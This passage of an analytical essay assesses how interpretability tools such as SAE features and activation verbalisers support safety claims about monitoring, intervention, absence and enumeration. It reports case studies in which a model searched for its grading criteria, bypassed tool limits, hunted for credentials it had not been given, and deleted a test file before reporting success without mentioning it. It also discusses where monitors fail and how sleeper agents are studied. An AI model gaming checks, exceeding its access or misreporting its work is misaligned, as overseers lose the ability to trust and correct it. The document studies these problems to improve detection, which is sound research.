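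Anthropic has used features in roughly this way. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a document describing the model and its safety tests), Anthropic reported experimenting with SAE features. Two months later, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, it described a system for monitoring transcripts from the model's training. Researchers used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts such as deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). They flagged a transcript if one of these features reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

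If the calibration set resembles ordinary transcripts, this threshold gives each feature a false alarm rate of about 1%, as in the example. With 50 independent features, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold, so the later steps have to remove most of the false alarms. Suppose that in the example they kept 90% of the correct alarms and removed 95% of the false ones. That would leave 810 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct, but the whole process would miss 190 deceptive responses instead of 100.

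The system did find real misbehaviour. A feature labelled "strategic manipulation" fired while the model searched its filesystem for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. Another, labelled "security bypass", fired as the model got around the limits of its tools to run commands directly. Reviewers could see in the transcripts what the model had done, so these findings don't depend on whether the features are monosemantic. Anthropic presents them as case studies and as evidence that such monitoring can be useful. In its account of the system, it doesn't estimate what share of alarms were correct or how many cases the features missed.

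The same card does include a useful check on another tool, an activation verbaliser, which is a model trained to describe activations in words. Anthropic used it to look for signs that Mythos Preview recognised a test without saying so. In safety audits, Mythos Preview showed awareness of being tested, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of turns. In about 2,700 turns of ordinary internal coding work, the verbaliser detected unspoken awareness in only seven, so its false alarm rate there can't have been much above 0.3%. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes. A similar comparison would make a monitoring claim about an SAE feature much easier to assess.

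By September, Anthropic was using internal evidence at a later stage. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an assessment in which researchers started with transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning. Starting there can greatly raise the base rate of deception. If 1 in 10 of these transcripts were deceptive, alarms from the feature in the example would be correct 91% of the time. But the researchers would not examine the internal activity behind any deception that the monitoring had missed.

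They also used a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into written descriptions, instead of SAE features. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that the outputs of earlier tools such as SAEs are informative but "don't speak for themselves". Written descriptions are easier to read, but they also need validation. Anthropic warned in the Mythos Preview card that its verbaliser sometimes invented details.

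### Intervention

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) contains the best example of a direct test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often remarked that it was being tested, and researchers wanted to know whether it behaved well because of this awareness. They chose ten SAE features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream", and four directions calculated from contrasting prompts. They suppressed each of these while the model responded to 100 scenarios designed to elicit unethical actions, such as deleting evidence.

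Without suppression, the model did nothing unethical in the 100 scenarios. Suppressing the chosen directions raised the rate of unethical behavior to 8–9% in the worst cases, and to between 0% and 5% in most of the others. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly had no such effect. This comparison is better evidence than a good label because it rules out the possibility that any strong disturbance would have made the model misbehave. The effect depended on the scenarios. In a second set of 50, the rate rose to a few percent, while in a third set about financial crime it stayed at zero.

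The experiment is strong evidence that suppressing some of these directions causes misbehaviour in some scenarios. Attributing that misbehaviour to a loss of *test awareness* also requires that the features represent what their labels suggest. Anthropic acknowledges that a direction could combine test awareness with a disposition to behave ethically, so suppressing it would remove both. It considers this less likely because the inputs that activate the features don't seem to concern ethics.

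Monosemanticity matters here, and the evidence for it consists of labels and examples. The feature for "fake or suspicious content", which had some of the most notable effects, could plausibly respond both to artificial scenarios and to suspicious requests. If it does, suppressing it might make the model less wary of wrongdoing. Suppressing it did make the model mention tests less often, but that would also happen if the feature responded to both.

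Anthropic also found that, without suppression, the activations of some of these features only weakly predicted which of 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model were misaligned. A feature can therefore affect behaviour when someone changes it and still be a poor detector of misalignment.

The Mythos Preview card describes a transcript in which the model hunted for login credentials it hadn't been given while a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing the feature reduced this behaviour, because the model went about the task in ordinary ways. Amplifying the feature also reduced it, because the model called the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate amplification made misbehaviour more common, while stronger amplification made it less common. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad.

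A researcher can't tell from a label like "unsafe and risky code" which of these effects to expect. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues listed this kind of mismatch between a feature's inputs and its effects as a possible problem they hadn't yet seen. Permanently suppressing such a feature is also risky. It would stop the credential hunting in this transcript, but it might also remove a warning that leads the model to refuse in other situations.

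### Absence

In the base-rate example, the feature does not activate on 989,110 responses, and 100 of these are deceptive. When the feature is inactive, the probability of deception therefore falls from 0.1% to about 0.01%. This is useful evidence, but it depends almost entirely on the assumption that the feature activates on 90% of deceptive responses. If it activated on only 30%, the probability would fall to about 0.07%, which is hardly better than not checking.

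Scores based on a feature's strongest activations can't distinguish these two cases. Researchers select the examples because the feature is active on them, so the examples never include a deceptive response that the feature misses. Adding random inactive examples barely helps. If the feature misses 70% of deceptive responses, the missed responses make up only 0.07% of the inactive ones, and a random sample of ten would include one less than 1% of the time.

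To measure missed cases, a researcher has to collect responses known to be deceptive and count those on which the feature doesn't fire. The sample can't be very small, because a feature that fired on all of 30 deceptive responses could still miss nearly 10% of such cases.

Because of absorption, even a feature that looks perfect will probably miss some cases. For example, a general feature for lying could fail to activate on lies about test results, so a claim that lying is absent should be based on checking a whole family of related features.

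The Mythos Preview card describes a case in which the absence of an active feature was probably misleading. The model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and later reported success without mentioning the deletion. Anthropic found active SAE features related to rule-breaking, but none related to being graded. The activation verbaliser, however, described thoughts about a grader at roughly 10% of tokens.

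Anthropic trusts the verbaliser here and suspects that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature. The verbaliser could be wrong, especially since its output may just reflect the instructions, which mentioned a reward for passing the tests. Even so, Anthropic was right not to treat the lack of a grading feature in the SAE's results as evidence that the model wasn't thinking about grading.

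### Enumeration

Templeton and colleagues explicitly did not claim to have found all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features. They thought their dictionaries were probably orders of magnitude too small even for the middle layer, the only one they covered. Finding every feature in every layer with the same methods would take much more computation than training the model had. They also had no way to know when they had found every feature.

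Even with a complete dictionary, researchers could miss relevant features because they would have to find them by their labels. Suppose 50 features are relevant to deception and each has a 95% chance of being labeled well enough for a search to find it. If labeling errors are independent, the chance of finding all 50 is only $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%.

Looking at the most active features is an unreliable way to find the ones that most affect a model's answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. A feature for his team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five whose removal most affected the answer "Sacramento", but it was only the 70th most active. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal had the most effect. Ranking features by their estimated effect on the answer found eight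 of those ten, although Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked.

A more realistic claim would cover only a particular behaviour. Researchers could list every feature in the dictionary whose removal changes that behaviour by more than a stated amount, and report how much of the behaviour these features leave unexplained.

### Are the scores too weak, or unnecessary?

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study*, an unsigned web page that assesses SAE features against 27 criteria, implies that current evidence is too weak to support one. It gives typical features its lowest rating, "Proposed", and says that the best ones approach the next level, "Causally suggestive". It objects that researchers haven't shown that other methods find the same features, that new training runs often produce different ones,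 and that researchers rarely rule out alternative labels. For example, a feature labeled "deception" might instead respond to formal language with negations. The page also calls the usual evidence circular, because researchers support a label with the same examples they used to write it.

Some of this criticism is too harsh. Explanation scores usually test labels on new passages, so a bad label can fail, and researchers have now measured both reproducibility and side effects for many features. Poor reproducibility is also a bigger problem for claims about a whole dictionary than for claims about one feature. But Mechanistic Validity is right to ask researchers to rule out other labels, and the uncertainty about the "fake or suspicious content" feature shows why.

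One can also argue that safety researchers don't need a general monosemanticity score. If a feature detected 90% of deceptive responses in a realistic test, with acceptably few false alarms, it doesn't matter what the feature responds to elsewhere. Likewise, the comparison with random features in the Sonnet 4.5 system card would be just as informative if the chosen features had very low explanation scores.

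This seems correct for situations that resemble the test. But researchers often have to test on staged deception, and whether the results carry over to real deception depends on what the feature responds to. A feature that responded to the artificial style of the staged scenarios would do well in testing but fail in use. Templeton and colleagues similarly argue that interpretability can support a safety case only if the analysis still holds for unfamiliar inputs. They saw some encouraging signs that it might, since many features responded sensibly to images even though the SAEs had been trained only on activations from text, and the feature for security vulnerabilities fired both on discussions of the subject and on vulnerable code.

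If only direct testing matters, there is also no particular reason to use an SAE. Researchers can test a simple probe in the same way, and probes have usually done at least as well. An SAE's main advantage is that it can reveal something nobody thought to look for. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model to forget a word, which it can't do, it replied that it had forgotten. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this reply. When they set the feature to twice its maximum activation, the reply instead contained the word and an explanation that the model couldn't really forget it. They say they might not have predicted that this feature would be involved.

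Scores may be most useful at this exploratory stage, for choosing which of millions of features to test. Van der Ben and colleagues similarly see experiments and explanation scores as complementary, because experiments are closer to behaviour but explanation scores are much easier to apply at scale.

### Proposals for better reporting

Van der Ben and colleagues turn their advice to repeat the draws into a formal Stability Check, which researchers can also run for other parts of the procedure. The scores pass if their ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked features in different runs overlap at least twice as much as expected by chance. They also want papers to report the corpus, the method for sampling passages, the number of draws and the explainer.

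The check would mainly strengthen presence claims and the choice of features for monitoring, but its thresholds are low for a safety application. With an ICC of 0.5, half of the variance in scores is error. In a pool of 250 features, two random lists of ten share 0.4 features on average, so lists that overlap twice as much as chance share fewer than one on average. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition for reliable comparisons, not a guarantee of validity.

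Stratified evaluation would support monitoring claims better. It samples examples from every level of activation, as the intruder test does, and then weights each level by how often it occurs. Suppose a label fits 95% of a feature's strongest activations and 5% of the rest, and the strongest make up 2% of the total. The label then fits only about 7% of the feature's activations. A researcher who reported both percentages could set the alarm's threshold sensibly, but reporting only the 95% would mislead readers. For absence claims, researchers also have to stratify the sample by behaviour and include enough deceptive responses of each kind to estimate how many the feature misses.

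Validity checklists cover more types of claim. *Mechanistic Validity* includes a check that a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical cases, which would help in evaluating claims about presence and monitoring. Its questions about side effects, and about whether several methods of changing the feature give similar results, would help with intervention claims. It also recommends that researchers say in advance what result would count against a label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a five-dimension framework for evaluating mechanistic interpretability claims in general. Such lists are good for finding missing evidence, but the number of criteria met would be a poor summary of the evidence, because an absence claim with no estimate of missed cases is weak however many other criteria it meets.

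Enumeration claims, and absence claims about unknown dangers, need a test with a known answer. Templeton and colleagues suggest studying which features are active in a sleeper agent, a model trained to misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger. Researchers who don't know the trigger could search the model's dictionary for signs of the hidden behaviour. If they found the behaviour in only half of such models, finding nothing in a new model would not be very reassuring.
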